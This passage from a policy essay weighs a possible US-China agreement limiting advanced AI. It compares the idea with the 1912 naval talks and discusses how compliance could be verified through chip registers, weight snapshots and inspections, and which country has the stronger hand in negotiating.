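Trump's cabinet is also divided about chips. According to KJZZ, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, favours selling them to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said that if America did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". This is another version of the inevitability argument, used to justify helping a rival instead of outrunning it.

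Some American politicians want much stronger limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. It is much harder for outsiders to tell who in Beijing would oppose a deal. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry publicly supports continued talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Washington would probably resist that, given Trump's views on global regulation.

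### How anyone could check a limit on AI

An agreement on AI could well fail because of problems with verification. Those problems did not cause the 1912 talks to fail, because naval attachés could count battleships in the shipyards.

The understanding about military decisions may be impossible to verify, because the same software could recommend a target to an officer or attack it without approval. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is only nominally involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions humans must make.

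A limit on training would be easier to check, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways of detecting a secret data centre or a forbidden training run. Some, such as satellite images and customs records, can be used without the other country's permission, but others, such as chips that report their location and inspections of data centres, require it.

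An inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what it is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to tell the difference:

1. The chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on.
2. Developers keep records of each training run, which inspectors can use to confirm how those weights came about.
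3. Inspectors monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

A simple calculation shows why the chip register matters. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 2 per cent of a country's registered chips, and inspectors examine 200 registered chips chosen at random. The chance that they miss the run is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If the run uses only 0.2 per cent of the chips, they miss it about two times in three, and would need to examine many more chips to be as likely to find it. If the run uses only unregistered chips, inspectors will never find it by sampling the register, however many chips they examine.

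Keeping a complete register would become harder as China makes more of its own chips. American export records can be used to track some of the chips Nvidia sells there, but not those made in Chinese factories. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced model it can buy with a licence, as it builds its own industry. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to set up a register before most of China's computing power comes from domestic chips. But Chinese inspectors would have to be able to count American chips too, and neither government has offered that.

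Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a smaller training run, so the two countries would have to keep negotiating lower limits for a cap to stay effective. A treaty limiting the number of battleships would have had a milder version of this problem, because navies kept fitting larger guns to their ships.

Inspectors would also create a security risk, since someone with enough access to confirm what a company is training might be able to steal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. This would make cheating harder, because a country would have to defeat every method.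 But they warn that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. The signers of the July letter, who work with AI systems every day, also thought the tools did not yet exist.

### Whether the leader should offer a limit

Critics of an agreement can point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. A battleship had few uses outside war and diplomacy, so a naval holiday would have saved both countries money. A company could use the same AI model to write software, look for new medicines or attack a computer network. Governments would struggle to verify limits on only the dangerous uses, and limiting the model itself would mean giving up the benefits too. Trump made the economic version of this objection after Shenzhen. Frudd reports that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

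This makes an AI agreement harder to implement than a naval one, but some things may still be countable. An agreement could cover only the few largest training runs and leave ordinary uses alone. It would miss dangers from smaller models, but that gap might be acceptable if the main worry is superintelligence.

A slowdown could also help the country that is behind. China could use the time to copy American methods or close the gap in chips, and a country that cheated during a freeze would gain more than it could in an open race. American officials have reason to worry about this, especially because current verification methods are weak.

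The usual reply is that a country has the most to bargain with while it leads. If the United States is twelve months ahead, it can pause for six months and still be ahead even if China ignores the agreement. If it is only three months ahead, it could lose its lead by pausing for that long. Trump says America is "leading in AI by a lot", which on this argument is a reason to negotiate now.

The reply is right about what the leader can safely give up, but the follower also has to want a deal. A country that expects to catch up can wait for better terms, as Tirpitz planned to do when he refused to negotiate until his fleet was complete. It may also take an offer to talk as a sign of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing its advantage. Wilhelm II drew a similar conclusion in 1912 from Britain's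 willingness to send an envoy.

Churchill later avoided waiting for German consent by announcing how many ships Britain would build for each German one. The United States could make a similar promise to keep its largest training runs below a certain size for as long as China did the same. China would not need to sign anything or admit to being behind. But Churchill could see what Germany was building, whereas the American government would need a reliable way to see large Chinese training runs. This strengthens the case for developing the tools requested in the July letter before the two countries agree on a limit. The work would have to be quick, because if Anthropic was right that others would match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months, much of the present American lead could disappear before the tools were ready.
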